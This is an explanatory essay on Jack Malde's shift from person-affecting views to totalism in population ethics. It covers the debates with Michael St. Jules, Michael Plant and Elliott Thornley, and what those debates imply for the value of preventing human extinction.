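# Jack Malde on population ethics and the value of preventing extinction

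## Jack Malde and the views in dispute

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, how many people will exist and how well their lives will go. Parents make such choices, and so do governments when they decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Much of the field concerns whether adding a happy person makes the world better, or whether it only matters how things go for people who will exist anyway.

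Jack Malde is an economist who used to give the second answer, abandoned it in 2020, and has since written about the consequences on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them have made preventing human extinction a priority. If adding happy people does not make the world better, a large part of the case for that priority no longer holds.

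### Malde's writings and two critics

Malde is a policy researcher in Washington, DC, who studies how AI affects the economy and the labour market. Malde recently worked on AI economic policy at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that looks for ways to share the economic gains from AI, and at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's page *Jack Malde*, Malde previously covered immigration and workforce policy there. Before that, Malde was a senior economist at the CBI, the British employers' federation, and worked at PwC and at Simetrica-Jacobs, a consultancy that measures social impact and wellbeing.

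Five posts contain most of what Malde has written on population ethics and extinction:

- "The problem with person-affecting views", 5 August 2020, which appears on the Forum's topic page *Person-affecting views*. Malde gives up the idea that creating happy people is neutral, because it seems to lead to inconsistent rankings, and accepts total utilitarianism without much enthusiasm.
- *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, 9 March 2021. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Malde defends a strong version of it against objections that seem to Malde to miss their target.
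- "What is a neutral life like?", 16 April 2022, on the zero point of wellbeing, below which a life is bad for the person living it.
- "A response to Michael Plant's review of What We Owe The Future", 4 October 2023. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the book, a defence of longtermism for general readers.
- *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, 31 August 2026, in which Malde doubts that human survival deserves the very high priority many longtermists give it.

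The posts appear under two account names, JackM and JKM. Malde has also commented on these posts and on other people's. The latest relevant comment with a date is from 1 September 2026.

These sources are all forum posts and comments, not peer-reviewed academic papers, and the 2020 post takes about three minutes to read. In the 2021 post, Malde disclaims being "any sort of authority on longtermism" and mentions that nobody had read the draft. Malde also openly borrows much of the philosophy. The diagrams in the 2020 post come from John Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004), and the wording of its central principle comes from Hilary Greaves's survey "Population Axiology" (2017). The posts are useful mainly as a record of the reasons a non-specialist gave for changing sides, and passing remarks in comment threads deserve less weight than the posts.

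Michael St. Jules defends the position Malde left. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) introduces St. Jules as an independent researcher whose topics include person-affecting views, decision theory and the indirect effects of human action on wild animals. St. Jules's Forum posts on the subject run from "Defending the Procreation Asymmetry with Conditional Interests" (October 2019) to "Actualism, asymmetry and extinction" (January 2025).

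Michael Plant is a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, a research group on wellbeing. He was also at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre when the dispute with Malde began. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a book review in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Plant (2023) wrote that the book's case for longtermism was unpersuasive. Malde replied to the review in an October 2023 post, and Plant answered him in the comments.

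### One choice, three verdicts

A population axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse when they may contain different people or different numbers of people. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) surveys five approaches to building one. Two of them, the total view and person-affecting views, matter for Malde.

On the total view, or totalism, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. The total is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good outcomes, with 1,000 units each. Extra wellbeing counts the same whether it goes to an existing person or comes from adding a new one. As Chappell and colleagues point out, creating a person at level 100 is slightly better than raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100, since the first adds 100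 units and the second adds 99. Total utilitarianism adds that we should bring about the better outcome.

The neutrality principle denies this. It holds that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if everyone else's wellbeing stays the same. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its slogan in 1973: we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

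Few people think it is morally neutral to create someone certain to suffer immensely for a whole lifetime. Malde made this point against Plant in 2023, doubting that one could find even a small number who do. Many who like Narveson's slogan therefore hold the procreation asymmetry instead of neutrality, the view that adding a bad life makes things worse but adding a good life does not make things better.

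Suppose a couple can have no child, a slightly happy child, a very happy child or a miserable one, and their choice doesn't affect anyone else's wellbeing. The numbers in the table are invented, and each verdict compares an option with having no child.

| Option | Child's wellbeing | Total view | Neutrality | Procreation asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
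| Slightly happy child | +5 | Better by 5 | Neither better nor worse | Not better |
| Very happy child | +80 | Better by 80 | Neither better nor worse | Not better |
| Miserable child | −60 | Worse by 60 | Neither better nor worse | Worse |

The total view also ranks the very happy child first, then the slightly happy one, then nobody, then the miserable one. The last two columns compare each happy child only with nobody, so they do not yet settle whether the very happy child is a better choice than the slightly happy one. Malde's 2020 argument starts from that open question.

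### Where person-affecting views come from

People who hold neutrality usually have a reason beyond intuition. A person-affecting view is any view built on the idea that an act or outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone. Chappell and colleagues derive neutrality from this idea in two steps. The first is the person-affecting restriction: if one outcome is better or worse than another, it must be better or worse for some person. The second is a claim about existence. Someone who exists in only one of two outcomes has no level of wellbeing in the other to compare, so existing cannot be better or worse for that person than not existing. It follows that the very happy child's life, however good, cannot make the outcome better.

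The same reasoning would imply that the couple does nothing bad in having the miserable child. The usual response is to accept that a life of suffering is bad for the person who lives it, even though there is no other state of that person to compare it with. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley states the second step more cautiously, as the claim that existing cannot be *better* for a person than not existing. This version leaves open whether existing can be worse, so it is compatible with the asymmetry.

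Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) posed most of the problems in population ethics, separated narrow person-affecting views from wide ones. On a narrow view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists in it. On a wide view, it can also be bad if another attainable outcome would have benefited its own inhabitants more. The dispute here is about narrow views. Some wide views allow that we have reason to create happy people, which puts them close to totalism on the question that divides Malde from the critics.

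Narrow views differ over whose wellbeing counts when we compare options. There are four main families:

- **Presentism.** Only people alive at the time of the choice count.
- **Actualism.** Only people who actually exist at some time, past, present or future, count.
- **Necessitarianism.** Only people who will exist whichever option we choose count.
- **Harm minimisation.** We should choose the option with the least total harm, where a person suffers harm by existing with less wellbeing than they could have had. People who never exist suffer none.

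In the couple's choice, a presentist considers all four options equally good, including having the miserable child, because no child is alive yet. A necessitarian reaches the same verdict because none of the possible children exists under all four options. Unlike a presentist, however, a necessitarian would count a child who will be born ten years from now whatever anyone does today.

Under actualism, oddly, the verdict depends on what the couple do. If they have the miserable child, that child is actual and the suffering counts against their choice. If they have no child, no actual child exists whose suffering could have given them a reason to refrain.

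Under harm minimisation, if the child would be the same in each case and never existing counts as level zero, the best the child could have had is +80. Having the very happy child or no child does no harm. The slightly happy child falls 75 short of what was possible, and the miserable child falls 140 short. So the couple may have no child or a very happy one, but should not have either of the others. This verdict is closer to ordinary opinion than those of the other three views, and the view implies the asymmetry without a separate assumption. An objection that succeeds against presentism may therefore not apply to harm minimisation, and so may not refute every person-affecting view.

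### Why the choice matters for extinction

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every life that might have come later. On any ordinary reading, all the views above count the deaths as a great loss, but they disagree about the lives that would never begin.

A rough calculation shows how much the total view and a narrow person-affecting view can differ about extinction. If the roughly 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, extinction tomorrow would deprive them of 320 billion years of life. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, that future would hold 8 quadrillion years of life, 25,000 times as many. On the total view, if those years would be about as good as the ones living people would lose, nearly all of the badness of extinction lies in the loss of that future. On a narrow person-affecting view, only the first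 figure counts. As Thornley puts the reply, the great majority of the extra years would go to people who "do not and need never exist".

The calculation assumes that future lives would be good. Malde noted in 2020 that the total view makes extinction dreadful only if this is true, and his 2026 post depends much more on the assumption. If future lives would be bad on balance, a totalist should want fewer of them. Someone who holds the strict asymmetry has even more reason to worry, because the good lives in a mixed future do nothing to offset the miserable ones. Chappell and colleagues therefore expect such a person to care little about the absence of future generations but a great deal about averting a dystopia.

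Longtermism is a separate claim from totalism, though people often confuse the two. According to Plant, MacAskill bases it on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger thesis, that in most of the important choices we face, what we ought to do depends mainly on possible effects on the far future. Malde explains this thesis in *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*.

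Greaves and MacAskill argue that the future holds a vast number of beings in expectation and that a benefit counts the same whenever it occurs, so even a small influence on the far future could outweigh everything we do for the present. The obvious objection is that the effects of most actions fade. They answer by pointing to "attractor states", conditions that tend to persist once the world has entered them. Extinction is the plainest example, and institutions and AI systems that last indefinitely could be others. Nobody has to forecast the distant future to see that one of these states might arrive within decades.

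Malde also reports that Greaves and MacAskill concede that preventing extinction has *astronomical* value only on the total view. This concession matters more for this dispute than the thesis itself. Their other proposals, such as limiting climate change, designing better institutions and giving advanced AI good goals, aim to raise the wellbeing of whoever lives later if humanity survives. They think any plausible axiology must count that as valuable. If they are right, a person could reject totalism and remain a longtermist, but would have to choose different projects.

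### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader because it also covers permanent bad states in which people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Writers don't always distinguish the two terms. Chappell and colleagues, for instance, introduce existential risks as threats to the survival of humankind. The difference matters in this dispute because an argument that creating happy people is neutral removes most of the reason to prevent extinction, but much less of the reason to prevent a dictatorship full of miserable lives.

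The meaning of "extinction" also depends on who has to die out. In March 2025 the EA Forum held a debate on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve the future in which we survive. The organisers defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that originates on Earth. By that definition, it would not be extinction if AI systems killed every human and then spread through the galaxy. Tremlett, who ran the event, wanted to add a condition about sentience, so that a world with no humans and only non-conscious machines would still count as extinction. The condition is essential for a totalist, who would value the machines' future only if the machines had lives that could go well.

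The opposite case, in which humans survive but lose control, may be more common. In a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill expects the human species to continue in most scenarios where AI takes power from humanity. A takeover that humans survived would be an existential catastrophe only if the future under AI control turned out permanently bad.

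## Two arguments against person-affecting views

In the 2020 post, Malde compares three states of the world to test whether creating a happy person can be neutral. A contains four people. B contains the same four, just as well off, plus a fifth person with low but positive wellbeing. C contains the same five as B, but the fifth is much better off. The numbers in the table are invented.

| State | First four people | Fifth person | Total |
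|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 each | – | 200 |
| B | 50 each | 5 | 205 |
| C | 50 each | 80 | 280 |

### The inconsistency in neutrality

Malde's argument has four steps:

1. B adds a person to A and leaves everyone else as they were. By the neutrality principle B is neither better nor worse than A, so the two are equally good.
2. C also adds one person to A and changes nothing else, so C and A are equally good.
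3. If B is as good as A, and A is as good as C, then by transitivity B is as good as C.
4. But B and C contain the same five people. Four of them do equally well in both, and the fifth is 75 units better off in C. So C is better than B.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. One commenter rejected step 4, arguing that extra happiness adds nothing to a life that already contains no suffering. Few people will want to accept that, and a person-affecting view gives them no reason to, since C is better for someone and worse for nobody.

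The argument comes from the philosopher John Broome, who draws a general lesson from it in *Should We Value Population?* (2005). Suppose that adding a person at some level of wellbeing is exactly as good as not adding them, and so is adding them at a higher level. The two resulting worlds must then be equally good, even though one is better for the added person and the same for everyone else. So there can be at most one neutral level. Adding someone above it makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse.

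The total view puts that level at zero, but the argument doesn't determine where it should be. Plant notes that MacAskill sets it slightly above zero to allow for moral uncertainty. Malde needed a further reason to choose totalism and found it in the impossibility theorems that Greaves surveys. According to these theorems, every population axiology violates some principle that looks compelling at first. Totalism seemed to Malde the "least objectionable" option.

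Broome gives up neutrality with regret, because so much ordinary reasoning depends on it. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the extra years lived by the people saved. They leave out those people's future children and later descendants, although the descendants' wellbeing will usually add up to far more. Only neutrality seems to justify leaving them out.

### Can the outcomes be incomparable?

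The most doubtful part of Malde's argument is the move from "neither better nor worse" to "equally good", which Malde doesn't defend. Many comparisons don't seem to work that way. Someone might think a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music, and still think so after the law firm raises its offer by $500. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra $500 would have made law the better choice. A defender of neutrality can say that A is incomparable with both B and C in the same way, so that C can be better than B without contradiction.

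Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Rabinowicz sets out the objection in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), using Adam, Eve and a possible third person, Cain. Suppose lives at levels 1 and 3 both count as neutral additions.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cain | 3 | 4 | – |
| Cain badly off | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Going from "No Cain" to "Equal shares" costs Eve one unit, which is bad, and adds Cain, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change plus a neutral change should be bad overall, but the defender of incomparability cannot say so. "Equal shares" is better than "Cain badly off", since Cain gains two units and Eve loses only one. If "No Cain" were better than "Equal shares", it would also be better than "Cain badly off", which neutrality rules out. Adding Cain has therefore cancelled Eve's loss, and by similar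 reasoning, an added person can cancel a gain.

This could matter a great deal in practice. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people, and to change the number of people ever born by even more. If a change in births makes outcomes incomparable, we might be unable to say that warming makes the world worse, despite the deaths.

Rabinowicz accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this is a good reason to reject it. He holds that two worlds are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. This position is consistent, so Malde's argument doesn't refute every form of neutrality. But a defender who adopts it has to give up the idea that made neutrality attractive, that new people don't affect the balance.

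A newer argument avoids the disputed step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting on the Forum as EJT, credits it to his colleague Tomi Francis in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024). Suppose a hundred people live at welfare level 40. It would be better if they lived at 41 and ten billion other people also lived at 41. It would be better still if the hundred went back to 40 and the ten billion rose to 100. By transitivity, this last outcome is better than the original, and it differs from the original only by adding ten billion happy people. Someone who accepts greedy neutrality can still block the first comparison by saying that the new lives cancel the hundred people's gain. That seems hard to believe when everyone who already exists is better off and all the new people are happy.

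### Transitivity and the money pump

One could also avoid the contradiction by rejecting transitivity, so that B and C are each equal to A but C is still better than B. Malde found this "too barmy" and preferred to give up the person-affecting view, but offered no further argument. Two years later, Rohin Shah gave one in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (2022). A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves them where they started but with less money.

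Shah imagines that a woman called Alice will not exist (World 1), will exist and be slightly happy (World 2), or will exist and be very happy (World 3). These match A, B and C. Someone who takes Narveson's slogan at face value would accept three trades:

1. Receive $0.01 to move from World 1 to World 2, because creating Alice is neutral and the cent is a gain.
2. Pay $1.00 to move from World 2 to World 3, because this makes Alice much happier.
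3. Receive $0.01 to move from World 3 to World 1, because whether Alice exists is neutral.

They end up back in World 1, $0.98 poorer. A compromise, such as counting the creation of happy people a tenth as much as helping existing ones, doesn't help much, because Shah can run the same money pump with different prices.

Thornley replied the next day that none of the four main families of person-affecting view would make all three trades. Presentists refuse the second because Alice does not exist yet, and necessitarians refuse it because her existence depends on their choice. Actualists may refuse the third, since Alice will then actually exist and her happiness counts. Harm minimisers refuse the first because Alice would be only slightly happy when she could have been happier.

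Shah conceded the point and explained that the argument was aimed at ordinary people's intuition, not philosophers' theories. Shah also described three of the families to someone new to population ethics, who found them all ridiculous. One person's reaction is not much evidence, but it does point to a real drawback. People who like Narveson's slogan may not like any of the theories that make it consistent.

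The four families escape Malde's argument in much the same way. A presentist can deny that C is better than B and say that A, B and C are all equally good. A harm minimiser who can choose any of the three ranks A and C equally and puts B below both, as with the couple's slightly happy child. Neither has to give up transitivity when all three are available. But the harm minimiser's comparison of A with B depends on whether C is available. St. Jules would rather accept that kind of dependence than give up the person-affecting approach.

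St. Jules also pointed out that the timing of the trades matters. If the second trade comes after Alice's birth, presentists and necessitarians will pay for it. They can then refuse the third, which would now mean killing her. If they see the second trade coming, they should refuse the first. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, objected in 2024 that a moral verdict should not change just because time has passed, because one would then have to call the hospital to find out whether the baby had been born. St. Jules replied that only presentism has this problem in Millwood's example.

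Totalists can be vulnerable to money pumps too. St. Jules noted that someone who maximises expected value, with no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, can be money-pumped using gambles with infinite expected value. Shah's argument is therefore best read as a case against an unrefined intuition. It gives people who hold that intuition a reason to change their view, but they could adopt a more careful person-affecting view instead of totalism.

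### The landmines

Malde's other main argument uses the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Who comes into existence depends on which egg and sperm meet, which depends on exactly when people conceive. A large policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the population will consist of different people than it would have without the policy.

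Plant used this fact against longtermism in the 2023 review. If we adopt some policy, Angela will never exist and Bob will exist instead. That isn't better for Angela, and on Plant's view it isn't better for Bob either, since existing is never better for a person than not existing. Plant concluded that MacAskill's premise that we can make future people's lives go better seems false.

Malde replied in October 2023 that the problem counts against the person-affecting view instead. Suppose someone buries millions of landmines in random places, set to explode in 200 years. The explosions will kill people, orphan children and leave others disabled for life. But burying the mines changes who will be born, so the victims would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living overall, the mines have made nobody worse off. A view that counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse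 for someone therefore implies that burying the mines is no worse than not burying them.

None of the four families handles this case well. Suppose the only options are to bury the mines or not. Presentists ignore the victims because they don't exist yet, and necessitarians ignore them because they would exist under only one option. Harm minimisers find no harm, because the victims could not have had better lives. Actualists count the victims once the mines are buried, but must then admit that the victims have good lives and would otherwise never have existed. The non-identity problem therefore applies to views that the money pump does not affect.

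The landmine case is persuasive partly because the person who buries the mines wants to hurt people, which one can condemn whatever one thinks about population ethics. Malde's other example, heavy carbon emissions that leave the planet much less pleasant for later generations, is a better test because the polluter need not want to hurt anyone. On a person-affecting view, the emissions are still not worse for anyone, at least among people far enough in the future. On the total view, both acts are wrong simply because they lower future wellbeing. Malde says the aim should be to improve the future, and that this doesn't require making it better for particular people.

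In a separate exchange of comments, Plant agreed that some person-affecting views imply that we can't really make the far future better for anyone. Philosophers usually treat this as a decisive reason to reject those views, but Plant suspected that they had been "too quick to dismiss" them. Malde asked whether anyone "bar a psychopath" would think it fine to bury the mines. Plant may be right about the philosophers, but that doesn't explain why burying the mines would be wrong.

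### The dispute over numbers

Malde and Plant also disagreed about how unusual Plant's position is. The review had claimed that many philosophers, after serious reflection, think neutrality is approximately correct, and cited Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts. Malde objected that two people are not "many", and could name three supporters (the third being Narveson) and eight opponents, including Broome, Greaves, Parfit and Peter Singer. Malde added that each of the 28 signatories of a public statement about the repugnant conclusion, an unwelcome implication of totalism, was probably an opponent too (five were already among the eight). This inference is weak because, as Plant describes the statement, the signatories said only that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, and someone could agree with that and still believe in neutrality.

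Plant replied that in seminars a large minority seem to hold person-affecting views, far more than hold totalism, and that philosophers treat these views as the default. He named Ralf Bader, David Heyd, David Boonin and Larry Temkin as other sympathetic authors. He also thought arguments should count for more than polls. Malde agreed, but thought Plant had brought up the numbers first.

The best evidence for Plant comes from Thornley (2024), an opponent of his view. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley cites eight philosophers who accept that we may create someone with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, and says their number is growing. Thornley cites four more, including Frick and Parfit, for developing person-affecting views that avoid this verdict. Parfit was also on Malde's list of opponents, so the count depends heavily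 on the criteria for inclusion. Plant's "many" seems fair for such a small field, although nobody in the exchange had a proper survey.

Malde had also accused Plant of giving a "very one-sided" account of the non-identity problem. Plant explained that he was writing for other philosophers, with a 1,500-word limit, and wanted to present the side of the debate that he thought MacAskill's book had neglected. Malde then called his accusation unfair and regretted the section's framing, but stood by its defence of longtermism.

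### Thornley's dilemma

Someone who accepts these arguments about value can still say that nobody has a duty to create an extra happy person, even if doing so would make the world better. Broome leaves room for this view because he rejects neutrality only as a claim about the goodness of outcomes. Thornley's paper argues against this view. The PhilPeople directory of philosophers lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

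Thornley calls a view person-affecting if it says that, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. Suppose we must create either Amy at level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Narrow views, in Thornley's sense, permit either choice. Wide views require us to create Bobby. Thornley then gives the narrow views a third option:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | – |
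| Bobby alone | – | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If a narrow view still permits creating Amy alone, it permits an option that is worse for her than creating both, even though the only other difference is that creating both adds a person with a good life. If it permits creating both, it lets us cut Bobby's wellbeing from 100 to 10 for the sake of one mediocre life. If it permits only creating Bobby alone, then adding the option of creating both, which is itself wrong to choose, makes it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this with an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

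Wide views avoid that problem but face another when the choices are made in sequence. Suppose we first decide whether to create Amy at level 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Taken separately, each choice is optional. If we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid.

A wide view could permit the sequence anyway. Thornley imagines two levers that control the choices. Pulling one and then the other would be permissible, but if somebody tied the levers together, pulling both at once would be wrong, even though the outcome would be the same. If the view forbids the sequence instead, we would need to know a friend's past decisions before we could tell them whether to have a child. The view could oblige them to have this child because they had a less happy one years ago, or forbid it because they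 once declined to have a happier one.

One commenter objected that Amy and Bobby are only hypothetical, and that we should not reason as if they already had identities. Thornley answered by restating the cases as choices about which pairs of egg and sperm to combine, and the same difficulties arose. The commenter also thought it reasonable to judge a sequence differently when people know in advance that they will face both choices. Thornley replied that, on that view, the first choice could create or remove a duty decades later.

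Malde's landmine argument relies on people agreeing that a certain act is wrong, and a growing number of philosophers are willing to deny the equivalent claim about Amy and Bobby. Thornley's dilemma still applies to them, and it also covers the wide views that were designed to avoid the original problem. But every branch of the dilemma leads to an implausible verdict rather than a contradiction. Someone who already thinks the available options can affect how two outcomes compare, as St. Jules does, may not mind much that a third option makes it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley's conclusion also implies that, other things being equal, we are *required* to create people who would have good lives, which many people will find about as hard to accept as anything in the dilemma.

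## The procreation asymmetry and the costs of totalism

St. Jules replied in the comments on Malde's 2020 post that adding a person can't always be neutral, because adding bad lives is bad. St. Jules prefers the procreation asymmetry to neutrality.

Malde replied that the asymmetry was "my long lost love", having held it quite strongly before coming to doubt it for the reasons in the post. The asymmetry agrees with neutrality about creating happy people, so the argument from states A, B and C applies to it too.

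Asymmetric views differ on whether good lives can offset bad ones. Suppose a policy adds ten people at level 50 and one at −60. This is a gain of 440 on the total view but a loss of 60 on the strict asymmetry, where the ten good lives count for nothing. St. Jules also describes a milder version on the profile page *All of MichaelStJules's Comments + Replies*, in which extra good lives can offset extra bad ones but never outweigh them. The policy's value is then zero at best. One miserable life no longer makes it bad to create an otherwise happy generation, but there is still no reason to create it.

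Another commenter on the 2020 post offered a rationale for treating happy and miserable lives differently. The commenter argued that ethics is largely about respecting other people's interests, and that people who never exist have none. Those who create someone must answer to that person, who could complain about a miserable life, or about a mediocre one when a better one was possible, but nobody can complain about not having been created. Most people think about parenthood in roughly this way: you needn't have children, but if you do, you owe them a high standard of care. Malde found the idea interesting and wanted to think about it more.

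A totalist can explain part of the same intuition differently. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Richard Yetter Chappell argues that we have no duty to procreate because such a duty would be "massively intrusive and demanding". Pregnancy alone is arguably a greater burden than donating a kidney. Morality doesn't require us to give up everything for the global poor either, and nobody infers that the poor don't matter. This explains well why couples may remain childless, but it doesn't apply when creating happy people would burden nobody, and those are the cases Malde and St. Jules disagree about.

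### Jam, peanut butter and crocodiles

St. Jules would escape Malde's argument by giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rather than transitivity. IIA is the principle that how two options compare does not depend on what else is available. Malde thought giving it up was "only slightly less barmy" than giving up transitivity. In Malde's view, it would be silly to choose jam over peanut butter and then, on learning that honey mustard was also available, decide that peanut butter had been the right choice. Malde admitted that the case for IIA rested only on this intuition.

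St. Jules replied that people who reject transitivity at least face money pumps, whereas St. Jules had yet to see a good argument for IIA. Value might be "essentially comparative", so that one can't measure a world's goodness in isolation. Giving up IIA also avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions that includes IIA.

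Another reply in the thread was that choosing a sandwich filling involves only one person's preferences, and that IIA could hold for each individual but fail for a group, especially when different options bring different people into existence. For example, suppose a third of voters rank three candidates X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the last third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, so X beats Y when only those two stand. When all three stand, their positions are symmetrical, so it is hard to see how X could still be ahead of Y.

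The philosopher Christopher Meacham joined the thread with a moral counterexample, which he credited to Pete Graham. Two people are drowning in a lake full of crocodiles. You can do nothing, or you can dive in and save one of them but lose a leg. Most people think that either is permissible, since nobody has to give up a leg. If a third option lets you save both people and lose the same leg, doing nothing still seems permissible, and so does saving both. But saving only one now seems wrong, even though it seemed permissible without the third option.

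One reply was that the example may show only that the ranking is incomplete. On this reading, saving both is better than saving one, and neither is comparable with doing nothing. If an act is permissible whenever no available act is better, all the verdicts follow, and no comparison between two options depends on a third. Malde himself answered that a pure consequentialist would rank the three options by how good their results are, and IIA would then seem compelling again.

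Meacham agreed that a consequentialist can consistently keep IIA, but he argued that ordinary moral judgement violates the principle, so conflict with IIA shouldn't count against a theory until someone has argued for it. The incomplete-ranking reply weakens his argument, because Malde's post is about which outcomes are better, and the lake case may leave IIA about betterness intact. But the reply doesn't help Malde much, since an incomplete ranking also lets people avoid the conclusion of the argument from A, B and C.

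### The repugnant conclusion

St. Jules also recommended dropping IIA to avoid the best-known objection to totalism. Ten billion people at wellbeing level 100 have a total wellbeing of 1 trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion. A totalist must prefer the second population, and would have to do so however good the first ten billion lives were, if the second population were large enough. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He compared the second population to a heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each. A big enough heap could hold more milk than any number of full bottles.

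Rejecting totalism doesn't solve the problem. St. Jules sets out the difficulty in "Repugnance and replacement", an April 2024 post on the topic page *Person-affecting views*. The post uses an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which one million people exist now and there are three possible futures.

| Future | The original million | 99 million extra people | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
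| A | 100 each | – | 100 million |
| A+ | 101 each | 1 each | 200 million |
| Z | 3 each | 3 each | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, since it benefits everyone who already exists and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. By transitivity, Z is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion on a small scale. But most people who compare A and Z directly prefer A.

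In 2020 St. Jules had already suggested that the ordinary reaction to this puzzle conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Creating the extra people at level 1 may be acceptable if nothing better is possible for them, but it looks like exploitation if they could have had level 3.

### A theory that minimises harm

Meacham turned this reaction into a theory in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012). He wanted to meet Parfit's challenge to find one account that solves the non-identity problem and avoids the repugnant conclusion, among other things. Arden Koehler, then a researcher at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports in *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations"* (2021) that the philosopher Hilary Greaves once called it the best theory she had seen "in person-affecting spirit".

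The theory belongs to the harm-minimising family, so it favours the outcome in which people fall least short, in total, of what they could have had. In Huemer's example, the harm in each future depends on what else is possible (figures in millions):

| Futures available | Harm in A | Harm in A+ | Harm in Z | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 1 | 0 | – | A+ |
| A+ and Z | – | 198 | 98 | Z |
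| A and Z | 0 | – | 97 | A |
| All three | 1 | 198 | 98 | A |

When only A and A+ are possible, A+ does no harm, because its extra people would otherwise not exist. Once Z is possible too, each of those 99 million people has 2 units less in A+ than they would in Z, and A becomes the best choice. The ranking is transitive within any one set of options, since it just orders harm totals, but it changes from one set to another, which is how the theory violates IIA.

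Harm minimisation alone fails Malde's landmine case, in which the victims would never have existed without the mines. Meacham adds a way of matching people across outcomes. Anyone alive before the choice is matched with themselves. The theory then pairs as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one, in whichever way makes the harm in the outcome smallest. A mine victim who lives at level 20 might have a counterpart who would have lived at 60 in the peaceful future. The theory treats them as the same subject for moral purposes, so the mines do 40 units of harm. Malde's strongest case against person-affecting views therefore doesn't refute this one. However, Meacham's view is what Thornley calls a wide view, because it requires us to create Bobby instead of Amy, and it still faces the problem about choices made in sequence.

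Koehler doubted that the matching had any independent justification. Why should it matter to me that someone I have nothing in common with would have been happier in my place? Koehler also thought the rule about minimizing harm looked like a device for getting the right answers. But giving up IIA seemed "not that bad" to Koehler, and less bad than the contradiction it removes.

Giving up IIA isn't enough to escape the paradox, though. The philosopher Rush Stewart shows that it persists under a weaker assumption called Path Independence, which says that the order in which one assesses the options shouldn't affect the final choice. Using the harm table, someone who compares A with A+ first, and then the winner with Z, ends up with Z, but someone who starts with A+ and Z ends up with A. A harm minimiser can reasonably reply that one should look at all the options at once. But the pairwise verdicts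 still form a cycle, which is what made intransitivity seem so odd in the first place, so Malde's description "only slightly less barmy" is about right for this theory.

Michelle Hutchinson raised a more damaging objection when she reviewed Koehler's summary. Suppose we can create three people at wellbeing levels 1, 2 and 3, three people all at level 2, or nobody. In the unequal group, the person at 1 could have had 2. In the equal group, one of the people at 2 could have had 3. Creating either group therefore does one unit of harm, while creating nobody does none. So under the theory it is wrong to create any of these people, even though all of them would be glad to be alive. Real choices nearly always allow more than one distribution of wellbeing, so this problem would arise constantly.

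Meacham pointed out that the matching doesn't cause this verdict, which would be the same if the same three people were in both groups. He considered matching only people who already exist, which would permit all three options. But that would also permit parents to give a child a life barely worth living when they could have given the same child a wonderful one without giving anything up. Meacham said he had no firm stance on which view is right and sometimes felt drawn to totalism.

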